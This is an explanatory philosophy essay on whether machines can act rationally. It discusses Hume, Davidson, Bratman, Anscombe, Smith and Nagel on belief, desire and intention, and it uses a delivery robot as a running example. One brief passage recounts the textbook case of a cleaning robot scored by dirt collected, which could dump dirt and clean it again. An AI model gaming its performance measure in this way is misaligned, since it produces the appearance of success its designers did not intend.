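# Can machines act rationally? Belief, desire, intention and Davidson's objection

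## What would it mean for a machine to act rationally?

In philosophy, an agent acts rationally when what it does makes sense given what it thinks and wants. On an account usually traced to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, this means doing what one believes will bring about what one desires. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that agents who plan also need intentions, and that intentions are a separate kind of mental state. On either account, a machine can act rationally only if it can have the right kinds of mental states, and philosophers disagree about what that would take. Donald Davidson, whose essays shaped much of the debate, set conditions that the computers of his day did not meet, but he did not hold that a thinking machine is impossible. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use "rational agent" as a technical term for a system that chooses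 well by a given measure, and rational machines in that sense are uncontroversial.

### Actions and events

A fire burning a log, ants building a nest and a man knitting a sweater are all activity of a sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a tradition, going back to Plato and Aristotle, that sets the knitting apart as something people do intentionally and by using their reason. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. If a tickle makes a sleeper's arm rise, the arm moves in the same way, but nobody has raised it. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all held that an action is an event caused by a desire or an act of will. Many philosophers now give that role to intentions, and some doubt that the subtraction makes sense.

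Davidson, in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, borrowed a more everyday example from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch. He thinks it may trip someone else, so he throws it into a hedge. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. The stumble happens to him, but he does everything else for a reason, and we understand each action once we know his reason for it.

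A single event can be described in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* discusses an example in which you turn on a light and so alert a burglar you didn't know was there. You turned on the light intentionally and alerted the burglar unintentionally, yet on Davidson's view there was only one action, and it was an action because you did it intentionally under at least one description. We say that a robot delivers parcels, just as we say that it wears out the carpet, but these verbs don't show whether the robot acts. On Davidson's view, it acts only if what it does is intentional under some description. Other philosophers would require less. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency, and a robot could perhaps be an agent in some simpler sense without ever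 acting for a reason.

A thing's behaviour may also be useful, even finely adapted to a purpose, without the thing having a reason for it. In *Rational Animals* (1982) Davidson imagined an observer watching a heat-seeking missile who can find no better explanation of its path than that it wants to destroy an airplane and believes it can do so by moving as it does. Davidson held that the observer might be justified in thinking this but would still be wrong. The missile's designers had that desire and those beliefs, and their reasons explain its flight. Part of Davidson's case was that the missile lacks the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have. The example therefore does not settle the case of a machine that has such a range, and in the same essay Davidson declined to decide whether a computer's origin is all that prevents it from being rational.

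### Propositional attitudes, intentions and intentionality

Beliefs, desires and intentions are propositional attitudes, Bertrand Russell's name for mental states directed at a possible state of affairs, such as hoping or fearing that something is so. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, sorts them by mode and content. A sick woman may both believe that she will get well and desire to get well. The two attitudes have the same content, that she gets well, but differ in mode. "Desire" here covers any state that moves an agent towards an end, including a grudging sense of duty as well as a craving.

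Content matters because it has logical properties. One belief can support or contradict another, and a belief about means can connect with a desire for an end. Low blood sugar can cause someone to act irritably, but it cannot conflict with her opinions or be her reason for acting that way.

Intention and intentionality are easy to confuse. An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and intentions are only one of the kinds of state that have it. My belief that the post office shuts at five has intentionality because it is about the post office, even if I don't intend to do anything involving the post office. A robot has intentions if it is ever settled on a course of action, and it has intentionality if any of its states is about anything. Whether it has intentionality is the more basic question, because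 nothing could intend to reach the mail room without a state that was about the mail room.

### Two senses of "rational"

"Rational" can mean reasoning and acting well, as opposed to "irrational", or being the kind of thing that can reason well or badly, as opposed to "non-rational". A stone that rolls down a hillside onto a road is non-rational. It is neither rational nor irrational in the first sense, because standards of good reasoning do not apply to it. A driver who sees the stone and accelerates towards it for no reason is irrational, and can be so only because those standards do apply to the driver.

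Davidson mostly used "rational" in the sense that contrasts with "non-rational". He wrote that neither a week-old infant nor a snail is a rational creature, though the infant will probably become one. To be a rational animal "is just to have propositional attitudes", however confused or absurd. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, he described irrationality as "a failure within the house of reason". Suppose, for example, that the man with the branch judges on the tram, all things considered, that going back is not worth the time and trouble, but goes back anyway. This is irrational, but it requires a good deal of rationality, because he must have a motive for returning, a judgement that the motive is outweighed, and a principle of acting on his best judgement.

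Some psychologists have cited experiments as proof that people are not rational animals. Ludwig discusses one of the best known, the selection task. Four cards show E, C, 5 and 4. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the subject must turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right cards are E and 4, since only a vowel paired with an even number breaks the rule. Many college students turn over E and 5. Ludwig replies that we can recognise this as an error only because we already assume the students understand the instructions and are trying to follow them, which is to take them as largely reasonable. He adds the philosopher Ernest Sosa's comparison with human eyesight, which falls short of some extrahuman standard, though it does not follow that most of us cannot see.

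I think the reply works, but only for the sense of "rational" whose opposite is "non-rational", because the students still got the answer wrong. Counting a machine's mistakes will not tell us whether it is rational in that sense. A pocket calculator makes almost no arithmetical errors, yet few people would say it reasons about numbers. A machine that made many errors might still be reasoning, though poorly.

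Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between the rational and the non-rational. Davidson thought that only creatures with language are rational. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that animals without full conceptual abilities can have their own reasons for action within particular contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". One of her conditions is that the animal must be capable of making mistakes.

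### The engineering definition

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the standard AI definition in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent, for them, is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Its behaviour is a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. A performance measure scores the resulting sequence of states of the environment, and a rational agent selects, for each possible history of perceptions, an action that it can expect to score highest, given that history and its built-in knowledge. In symbols, with *e* for the evidence and built-in knowledge, *h* for a possible course of events and *M* for the performance measure, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises

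$$\sum_h P(h \mid a, e)\, M(h).$$

The probabilities matter because the definition concerns expected success, not actual success. In Russell and Norvig's example, a pedestrian acts rationally in crossing an empty street to greet a friend, even though a cargo door falls from an airliner and kills the pedestrian.

The measure of a machine's success usually comes from its designer. If a designer scores a vacuum-cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it picks up, the best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it again, so Russell and Norvig recommend awarding points for a clean floor instead. They also describe a simple cleaner with only two squares to look after, which sucks up any dirt on its current square and otherwise moves to the other. This program is rational if the measure rewards clean squares, but the same program is irrational if the designer also penalizes each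 movement, because it keeps moving back and forth after the floor is clean.

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, go further and judge an agent "solely by how it acts". They count thermostats, worms and companies as agents. This way of talking is still common in teaching. For example, Helmert (2026), in *Rational Agents*, lecture slides from the University of Basel, introduces AI as the study of systems that act rationally.

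The engineering definition of rationality addresses a different question from the philosophers'. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, and they deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They remark that one could treat a calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Kibble, in *Communication Breakdown?* (2017), borrows a distinction from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who thinks that a theory of rationality has to guide action, assess it and explain it. The engineering definition is best suited to guidance, since a designer can use it to decide which actions a system should select. Philosophers of action have mostly wanted to explain actions by the reasons that the agent itself had.

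### The delivery robot

Poole and Mackworth's textbook also describes a robot that makes a good test case. In *Prototypical Applications*, it carries parcels and drinks around a building of laboratories and offices with a hazardous stairway. Its designer gives it prior knowledge, such as a map. It also has goals about what to deliver and when, preferences about trading speed against safety, a record of past experience, and signals from its cameras and other sensors. In *Planning with Uncertainty*, the robot must get from an office to the mail room. If it takes the short route, it risks slipping off course and falling down the stairs. The long route is slower but makes an accident less likely.

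As an invented example, suppose the short corridor takes two minutes, the long route takes six, and a fall adds an hour. The chance of a fall is one in ten in the corridor and one in a hundred on the long route. The expected time is 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 8 minutes by the corridor and 6 + 0.01 × 60 = 6.6 minutes by the long route, so by the engineering definition a rational robot takes the long route. If someone puts up a barrier that halves the risk in the corridor, the expected time there drops to 5 minutes and a rational robot takes the corridor.

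One robot might compute these sums on every trip, while another looks up its route in a table that an engineer worked out in advance. If the table covers every case that will ever arise, the two robots behave identically, so they are equally rational by the engineering definition. Did either of them have a *reason* for going the long way?

If a human porter had made the same choice, she might explain that the floor by the stairs was slippery. We would take her to have gone the long way because she believed the corridor was risky and wanted to arrive safely. For the robot to have a reason in this sense, it too would need a belief about the two routes and a desire, and these would have to explain its choice. An engineer may well say that the robot "thought the stairs were dangerous", but it is hard to know whether this is literally true, as it is of the porter, or a convenient way of talking,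 as Davidson took such talk to be with the missile.

Someone who denies that the robot had a reason may think it lacks a kind of state that rational action needs. Perhaps it compares routes but never settles on one, and so has no intention. Or they may think that nothing about the robot amounts to a belief or a desire, whatever its programmers named its files. The first objection is about which mental states rational action needs, and the second is about what it takes for a system to have them. People arguing about rational machines tend to confuse these questions, but they are separate. For example, a follower of Hume, who thinks belief and desire are enough, may set much stricter conditions for having those states than a follower of Bratman, who also requires intention.

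Representationalists say that a system has a belief or desire only if it contains an inner state that represents the thing believed or desired and plays the right part in causing what the system does. Interpretationists say that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable, based on what one does and says, as a largely rational agent who has them.

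## How do a belief and a desire explain an action?

The porter who goes the long way to the mail room believes that the floor by the stairs is slippery and wants to arrive safely. Neither state would explain her choice without the other. Someone with the same belief who wanted to fall and claim the insurance could head straight for the stairs, and so could someone with the same desire who thought the floor was dry. The Humean theory is the much stronger claim that every action done for a reason has an explanation of this kind. Its defenders have had to explain why a belief could never be enough alone, and how the two states are connected with the action.

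### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He used "reason" to mean the capacity to discover truths, and "passions" to include desires and emotions of every strength. He was attacking the common idea that reason and passion fight for control of us and that we are good only when reason wins.

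Hume held that reasoning either works out abstract relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds causes and effects from experience. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to pay his debt and go to market, and he needs to know how much money that will take. The total doesn't influence him by itself. Causal reasoning doesn't move us by itself either. When we expect pain or pleasure from a thing, we feel aversion or attraction to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we think would cause or prevent it. Reasoning finds these connections, so our actions change as our reasoning changes. But if we cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other would not move us to act.

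If reason cannot produce an impulse, it cannot hold a passion back either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. Hume therefore concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On his view, we use reason to find the means to our ends, but not to set those ends.

Hume also argued that a passion, unlike a judgement, cannot conflict with reason, because it does not represent the world and so cannot represent it wrongly. A man's anger, he thought, no more refers to some other thing than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall. We call a passion unreasonable when it comes with a false belief that something exists or that some means will work, but even then, strictly, only the belief is unreasonable. For example, you may want a fruit because you expect it to taste wonderful, and stop wanting it when someone convinces you that it won't. On Hume's view,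 even a man who would let the whole world perish to save his finger from a scratch is not being unreasonable, provided he makes no such mistake.

Hume had an explanation for why reason seems to overrule our desires. Some passions, such as kindness to children or the love of life, cause so little disturbance that we know them mainly by their effects. We mistake these calm passions for reason because reasoning is calm too. He thought that what we call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones. Humeans still give this explanation when critics point to people who act from duty against their inclinations.

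### The modern theory

In Book III of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, and that actions, being neither true nor false, can neither conform to reason nor go against it. Suppose a woman wants more than anything to catch the last train, knows that she must leave now, and stays on the sofa. Most modern Humeans would call her irrational, but by Hume's strict standard she has made no error of reasoning, as long as her beliefs are true. The idea that acting rationally means doing what one believes will achieve what one desires is a later addition to his account of what moves us.

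Modern Humeans also hold that desires have contents. A desire that the parcel arrive by noon, for example, is about the parcel. This is hard to reconcile with Hume's remark that passions represent nothing, but the modern theory requires it, because a belief about how to get the parcel there by noon can combine with a desire only if the desire is about the same thing.

The theory concerns the reasons that move people to act, which may be very bad ones. Michael Smith, its best-known recent defender, uses "motivating reason" in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) for the pair of desire and means-end belief that causes and explains an action, and "normative reason" for a consideration that would justify it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply this distinction to a drunk who is standing on someone's foot. He has a normative reason to get off, but his motivating reason for staying is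 his desire to hurt the person and his belief that standing there hurts them. His drunkenness may have caused him to think this was the best way to hurt them, but it was not a reason he acted on.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually explain why a belief couldn't play the role of a desire by pointing to a difference in "direction of fit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups believing with suspecting and expecting, and desiring with wishing and hoping. Attitudes in the first group have a mind-to-world direction of fit, because they are supposed to match how things are. Those in the second have a world-to-mind direction, because they set how things are to be.

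The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), where a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both say butter and the man has bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his list, which he should correct, while the shopper's mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" on his list would not put it right.

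Lists have these directions only because of how people use them, so the directions of states of mind need a further explanation. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, proposed that the difference lies in what happens when a person perceives that something is not so. A belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to change things. A porter who believes that the mail room is open stops believing it when she finds the door locked. If she wants the mail room to be open, she still wants this after finding the door locked, and she looks for the key.

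Smith used this to argue for the Humean theory. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal, since acting for a reason always means pursuing something. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world is supposed to fit, and any such state is a desire. So every motivating reason includes a desire. It must also include a belief, because a goal alone does not determine how to pursue it. Since beliefs and desires respond to the same perception in opposite ways, Smith took them to be distinct states, either of which a person could have without the other.

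Some desires, however, fade when there is no hope of satisfying them. A student may want a place on a course until she hears that it is full, and then no longer want one. Bad news ended her desire, much as it would have ended a belief. A Humean can answer that the porter's belief goes as soon as she sees that the door *is* locked, while the student's desire went only when she learned that she had lost her chance for good. This seems to save the distinction in most cases, but it also shows that the test describes a tendency rather than a sharp division.

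Smith's test can be applied to machines. The delivery robot might delete "corridor clear" from its map when its camera shows a barrier, while an order to deliver a parcel stays in its queue and keeps the robot moving until the parcel arrives. In this one respect, the map entry behaves like a belief and the order like a desire. Interpretationists and representationalists disagree about whether behaving in these ways is enough for having beliefs and desires.

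### Davidson on reasons and causes

In the 1950s many philosophers, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that reasons could not be causes. On their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" (an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*) did not cite a cause of his kneeling. They thought a reason makes sense of an action by fitting it into a pattern, as when we learn that an odd move was a knight's gambit or the repayment of a debt. Davidson did more than anyone to change this view with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

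Davidson argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believe that their action is of that kind. He called this pair the "primary reason" for the action. A gardener who pulls up weeds has a pro-attitude towards whatever will make her lawn beautiful, and believes that pulling up weeds will. We seldom mention both the attitude and the belief, because one usually makes the other obvious. Pro-attitudes include urges, moral views, economic prejudices and passing fancies, and a person need not judge the action to be a good idea. A man might have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it was worth doing, even when he gave in.

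A pro-attitude is more general than the action it explains. If you want to turn on the light, you could satisfy that desire by flipping the switch now or a second later, with either hand, but your action happens at one moment and in one way. The desire also explains your action only under some descriptions. It explains why you turned on the light but not why you alerted the burglar, although for Davidson these are the same action.

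A primary reason shows that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for the action. Davidson called this a "somewhat anaemic" kind of justification, and his opponents thought explanations by reasons provide nothing more. He replied that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. More justification can't explain why that was his reason, since the cream soda justifies the trip too. On Davidson's view, the difference is that only the haircut pair caused Larry to go.

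This argument, as Davidson presented it, rests on the lack of a good alternative. Some philosophers have tried to supply one. They hold that an explanation by reasons cites a goal and no cause, and they distinguish the agent's actual goal from a merely possible one by asking what she would have done if things had been different. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from them, Mary thinks asparagus is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefits, she ate it for her health. The test is a good one, but Davidson's defenders can ask what makes these conditionals true, if not that one of her desires caused her to eat it.

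The most popular argument against treating beliefs and desires as causes of action was that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. The philosopher A. I. Melden argued that a driver's desire to signal a turn could not cause the signalling, because he would not count as signalling intentionally unless he wanted to signal. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. For example, "sunburn" means a burn caused by the sun, but the sun still causes it.

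Others objected that causes require laws, and that no law connects wanting something with doing it. People under the same threat don't all respond alike. Davidson agreed that there are no such strict laws, but denied that we need them. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* might cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages, and the laws that would predict the damage precisely would not mention hurricanes or catastrophes either. In the same way, the laws behind human action may be neurological, chemical or physical. If this is right, a full account of a robot's circuits would not by itself rule out explaining its behaviour by reasons, any more than a full account of the porter's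 neurons would rule out explaining her behaviour that way.

Melden also feared that causes would turn an agent into the "helpless victim" of what goes on inside her. Davidson thought this assumed that every cause must have an agent behind it. Some causes have none, including a person's own beliefs and desires. When these cause what she does and are also her reasons for doing it, the action is hers.

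In 1963 Davidson thought the theory needed only a belief and a desire to explain an action. He held that speaking of the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action in terms of its reasons, a view he later gave up.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe started from the question "Why?" rather than from causes. She characterised intentional actions as those to which the question applies in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A man who says he jumped because a loud noise startled him has given a cause, but not a reason for acting.

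In Anscombe's best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a man is moving his arm up and down. If you ask why, the answer is that he is operating a pump. He is operating the pump to get water into a house, and he is doing that to poison the people inside, because he hopes their deaths will bring about world peace. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing and shows how one thing is a means to the next. But if you ask him why he is pumping water and he sincerely replies, "I wasn't aware I was doing that", the question doesn't apply, and he is not pumping water intentionally.

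Anscombe holds that an agent must know, without observation, what she is doing. You can know what you are writing on a board without looking, though you would have to look to find out what someone else is writing there. This knowledge is part of what makes the action what it is. If you write the wrong word, the mistake is in the writing, just as it was in the shopping when the man bought margarine.

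Critics doubt that the pump example proves this much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "I didn't realise" usually expresses complete unawareness, so the man's reply shows at most that an agent cannot be completely unaware of an intentional action. The man could also have learned from the question that he was pumping, so he may not have known it before he was asked.

Asking "Why?" also doesn't seem to solve Davidson's problem. Davidson imagined someone who poisons a man, Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. Asked why, the poisoner might sincerely mention only the mercy and be wrong about himself. If so, there is a fact about which reason moved him, and his answer does not settle it. Still, an agent usually understands what she is doing while she does it and can adjust it to suit her purpose. Anscombe's account captures this, and we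 can easily miss it if we look only for a state that comes before the movement. A robot that could find out what it was doing only by consulting a log of its movements would not meet Anscombe's condition.

### Adding numbers

Explaining an action by one belief and one desire leaves out everything that spoke against it. Davidson noted that what we later call *the* reason was often, when the agent acted, only one consideration among many, and that a theory for predicting action would have to measure the force of competing desires and beliefs. Decision theory does this by giving both of them numbers. The number for a belief is a probability, which measures how confident the agent is. The number for a desire is a utility, which measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* has the same form as the sum in Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent,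 with the agent's utilities in place of the designer's performance measure:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(a, s),$$

where *s* ranges over the ways things might turn out. A rational agent picks an action with the highest total.

Leave aside the danger on the stairs, and suppose that the delivery robot only wants to arrive soon. The short corridor is open with probability 0.7. It takes 2 minutes if it is open and 10 if it is blocked, because the robot then has to turn round. The long route always takes 5. By the short corridor the journey takes on average

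$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.4 \text{ minutes},$$

which is less than 5, so the robot should take the corridor. It should do so even though it will be late three times in ten. In general, if the probability that the corridor is open is *p*, the average is 10 − 8*p* minutes, and the corridor is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.625.

If the robot's belief stays the same but it now cares only about delivering the parcel within six minutes, after which the parcel is worthless, it should take the long route. That route always meets the deadline, while the corridor meets it with probability 0.7. The robot should also take the long route if it wants to arrive soon but gives the corridor only an even chance of being open, since the corridor trip then averages 6 minutes. Two robots could therefore make the same choice with different beliefs and desires. A single choice reveals a preference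 only to someone who already knows what the agent believes, which limits what economists can mean when they say, as they often do, that an agent's actions reveal its preferences, an idea the MIT OpenCourseWare notes call attractively hard-headed.

The probabilities may also be poorly supported. Smith distinguishes what it makes sense to do given the agent's actual expectations from what it would make sense to do if those expectations reflected all the available evidence. If the robot's camera recorded a barrier going up but the robot kept its estimate at 0.7, the corridor would be the best choice given that estimate, but perhaps not given the evidence. Smith also thinks that agents can be criticized when the strength of their desire for a means is out of proportion to how much they want the end and how confident they are that the means will work. Hume's account did not allow for this criticism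 of desire.

The calculation does not show whether the numbers are the robot's beliefs and desires. On the Humean theory, the probabilities have to measure the agent's own confidence, and the utilities have to measure its own desires. If a robot only looks up its route in an engineer's table, the belief and desire that explain its turn into the corridor are the engineer's. A second robot might store the figure 0.7, lower it whenever it met a barrier, and use the new figure to plan other errands. That looks more like having a belief about the corridor, though the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

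### Causing an action in the wrong way

A suitable belief and desire can cause a matching movement without the agent acting for that reason, so acting for a reason can't be defined simply as doing something because such a pair causes it. The best-known counterexample is Davidson's own, from a 1973 essay. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip and the other man falls. His belief and desire caused him to loosen his hold, and they would have made sense of his doing it on purpose, but he did not do it on purpose. Philosophers call such cases "deviant causal chains".

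Adding a step in which the belief and the desire make the climber *want* to loosen his hold does not help, because that want might unnerve him too. Nor do a belief and a desire always lead to action when they fit together. Davidson pointed out that someone can want a thing, believe that a certain action is the best way to get it, and never put the two together, just as people can fail to draw conclusions from their beliefs.

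In other cases the deviance comes after the agent has acted. In an example Davidson borrowed from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses badly, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired the gun intentionally and got the death he wanted, but we would hardly say he killed his enemy intentionally. A fairly promising answer is that the result must come about roughly as the agent planned, and the gunman did not plan a stampede. This answer doesn't solve the climber's case, where the deviance comes before he has done anything.

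The main solution to the climber's case is to require that the agent's mental states guide the movement as well as cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the climber had let go on purpose, he would have opened his hands differently on a stickier rope, and he would have done something else if he had discovered a safety latch fixing the rope to his hips. His trembling hands would not adjust to either circumstance. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that causal theories mistakenly look at what precedes a movement instead of what goes on during it.

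Guidance explains why the climber did not act, but it is hard to define guidance without including other deviant cases. Suppose a surgeon monitors a paralysed man's brain and, whenever the man tries to move his arm, decides to help by moving it for him in exactly the way he wants. The arm's movements respond to the man's desires in fine detail. Some would say that he is moving his arm by an unusual route, and others would say that the surgeon is moving it. To rule this case out, we would have to say which kinds of responsiveness count as guidance, which is close to the question we started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution, though it adds that rivals to the causal theory may face similar problems.

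Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. He still thought that reasons are causes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, he came to regard the causal theory as giving only necessary conditions for acting. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, proposes to stop trying to rescue the causal theory and to explain action in terms of control instead. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and do nothing to change them, but is still in control because they are ready to step in. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, thinks philosophers went wrong by looking for some local feature of the belief and desire, or of the brain states that realise them. If a mental state is a reason only because of how it fits with the rest of a person's mind,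 no such feature could explain what it is to cause an action *as* a reason.

Machines can have deviant chains too. Suppose the delivery robot works out that the stairs are dangerous, but the calculation overheats its processor and the motors cut out just before it reaches them. Its estimate of the danger caused it to stop where it should, but it did not stop for the reason that the stairs were dangerous. The case would be different if the robot had used the estimate to compare routes and then kept steering towards the one it ranked best. Engineers can often trace which of these happened. So even if the robot has states that deserve to be called a belief and a desire, showing that they caused a movement is not enough to show that it acted for a reason.

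### Can a belief about duty be enough?

A shop assistant at the end of a long day notices that a customer has paid twice. He doesn't know her, he won't be found out, and he would much rather go home. But he thinks he ought to tell her, and he runs after her. We would naturally say that his belief about what he ought to do moved him, without any desire.

Thomas Nagel gave the classic version of this objection in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Nagel accepted that whenever someone acts for a reason, we can say that the person wanted to do it. But some desires, such as hunger, come over us, while we arrive at others by thinking. A person who sees that the refrigerator is empty and decides to go shopping acquires a desire to shop because of other reasons. Perhaps the assistant wants to catch the customer only in this sense. If so, his desire results from his being moved by his belief, so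 it cannot be what made the belief move him. *Empirical and Rational Normativity* names Derek Parfit, Christine Korsgaard and John Searle alongside Nagel as critics who have raised problems about the causal role of desire.

A Humean can reply that a sense of duty is itself a pro-attitude, so the assistant did have a desire in the broad sense. This fits Davidson, who included thinking something dutiful among the pro-attitudes. But the reply doesn't refute Nagel. If "desire" just means whatever moves an agent, Nagel can accept that every action involves a desire and still hold that a belief produced it. The Humean needs to say that the assistant already had a desire that did not come from his belief about this customer, perhaps a standing wish to treat people fairly.

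The assistant may not have been thinking of any such wish, but Smith, drawing on earlier work with Philip Pettit, argues that a desire can explain an action from the background. When someone who desires to help those in need sees a person in need and helps, she attends to that person's need. Her desire explains why the need mattered to her, but it is not one of the things she considered. So the fact that the assistant thought only about the customer's money doesn't show that he had no desire. Hume's calm passions would be hard to notice for much the same reason.

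Humeans also point out that people can share a belief about duty and differ in what they do. On another evening, exhausted or depressed, the assistant might believe just as sincerely that he ought to go after the customer, yet feel no inclination to do so. His belief is the same, so what is missing seems to be something else, most obviously a desire. Nagel's side can reply that this shows only that beliefs do not always move us. A tired person may also fail to draw an obvious conclusion from things she believes, and we then say that she was not thinking properly, rather than that she lacked a premise. If every step in reasoning needed a further premise, we would never reach a conclusion. Perhaps acting on a belief about what one ought to do is also a step that needs no further premise.

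Someone can accept the Humean theory of motivation and still reject Hume's view that preferring the world's destruction is not contrary to reason. Smith agrees that desires and means-end beliefs explain our actions, but argues that desires can be open to reasoned criticism, for instance when they do not fit together into a coherent whole. On this kind of view, the assistant may need a desire to be moved to act, and yet be at fault as a reasoner if he lacks it.

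In a machine, someone has to build whatever connects the "ought" with the action. A programmer might give the delivery robot a list of its duties and a controller that carries out whatever is on the list. A Humean and a follower of Nagel would predict the same deliveries from this robot, but they could describe the controller differently. The Humean could say that the controller functions as a standing desire to do its duty, because it disposes the robot to do what the robot represents as its duty. The follower of Nagel could say that the controller is part of how the robot gets from what it represents to what it does, and is no more a desire than a rule of inference is a belief.

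## Why did Bratman add intention to belief and desire?

A belief and a desire can explain an action, but people can also intend for months to do something without taking any step towards it. Davidson's 1963 theory had no place for such intentions, because it treated talk of a person's intention as a way of redescribing what she was already doing. He later proposed that an intention is a judgement about what it would be desirable to do. Bratman thought this still left out what intentions do between the time we form them and the time we act.

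### Davidson's change of mind

In his 1978 essay "Intending", Davidson imagined a man who intends to build a squirrel house but has never deliberated about it and may never try to build one. If the man were nailing boards together, the 1963 theory could explain this by the desire and belief that caused it. But he differs from someone without the intention even while he is doing nothing, when his desire and belief have caused no action. Davidson called this kind of intending "pure intending".

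It would be strange if the man's state vanished when he picked up a hammer. Someone writing the word "action" intends, while forming the "a", to write a "c" next, and it is hard to see how this attitude differs from the one they had just before starting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalizes the point: almost everything we do takes time, and early in an action our relation to its completion is the same as our relation to actions we have yet to begin. So if there is a state of intending in the pure case, there is probably one in ordinary action too.

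Davidson denied that intending to do something is believing that one will do it. A man pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may doubt that he is succeeding, but if all ten come out, he made them intentionally. Reasons for intending also differ from reasons for believing. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to shorten his sail because the boat might otherwise capsize. The danger is a good reason to shorten the sail, but it is not in itself evidence that he will. Davidson also denied that intending is a kind of wanting. Someone may want to go to London next week but not intend to, because the trip would interfere with things she wants more.

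His own proposal starts from conflicts between reasons. If a sweet is poisonous, eating it is desirable in so far as it is sweet and undesirable in so far as it is poisonous, and a person can accept both judgements without contradiction. Davidson called these "prima facie" judgements and thought that ordinary desires correspond to them. Someone who acts has judged the action desirable, with no "in so far as". Davidson called this an "all-out" judgement, and he held that an intention for the future is an all-out judgement about one's own future action, made in the light of what one expects to be the case. If you intend to eat something sweet after dinner, you needn't add "unless it is poisonous", because you are assuming it won't be.

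Davidson still counted intentions among the pro-attitudes, so in the broad sense of "desire" an intention is a desire too. But he had given up the idea that talk of intentions is only talk of actions and of the desires and beliefs behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, virtually all work since then has followed him in accepting a state of intending. *Disjunctivism about Intending* is an exception. It proposes that someone who acts with the intention of doing a thing is either doing it intentionally or failing in an attempt of a certain kind, with no state of intention common to both cases. A view like this needs some other account of the man with the squirrel house, who has neither started nor failed.

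### Settling between equally good options

Bratman agreed that intentions are real states but doubted that they are judgements of desirability. Suppose the delivery robot puts the chance that the short corridor is open at 0.625, so that both routes to the mail room take 5 minutes on average. If an all-out judgement in favour of the corridor means that the corridor is at least as good as the long route, the robot can make the same judgement about the long route. It would then intend to go both ways, knowing that it can go only one. If the judgement means that the corridor is *better*, the robot can't make it about either route, so it can't intend to take either.

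People break such ties easily. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that we sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that our desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Settling on one changes how we behave. A porter who has picked the corridor will borrow the key to its far door and tell a colleague to meet her there. She does this because she has settled on the corridor, not because she thinks it any better than before or wants to go that way for its own sake.

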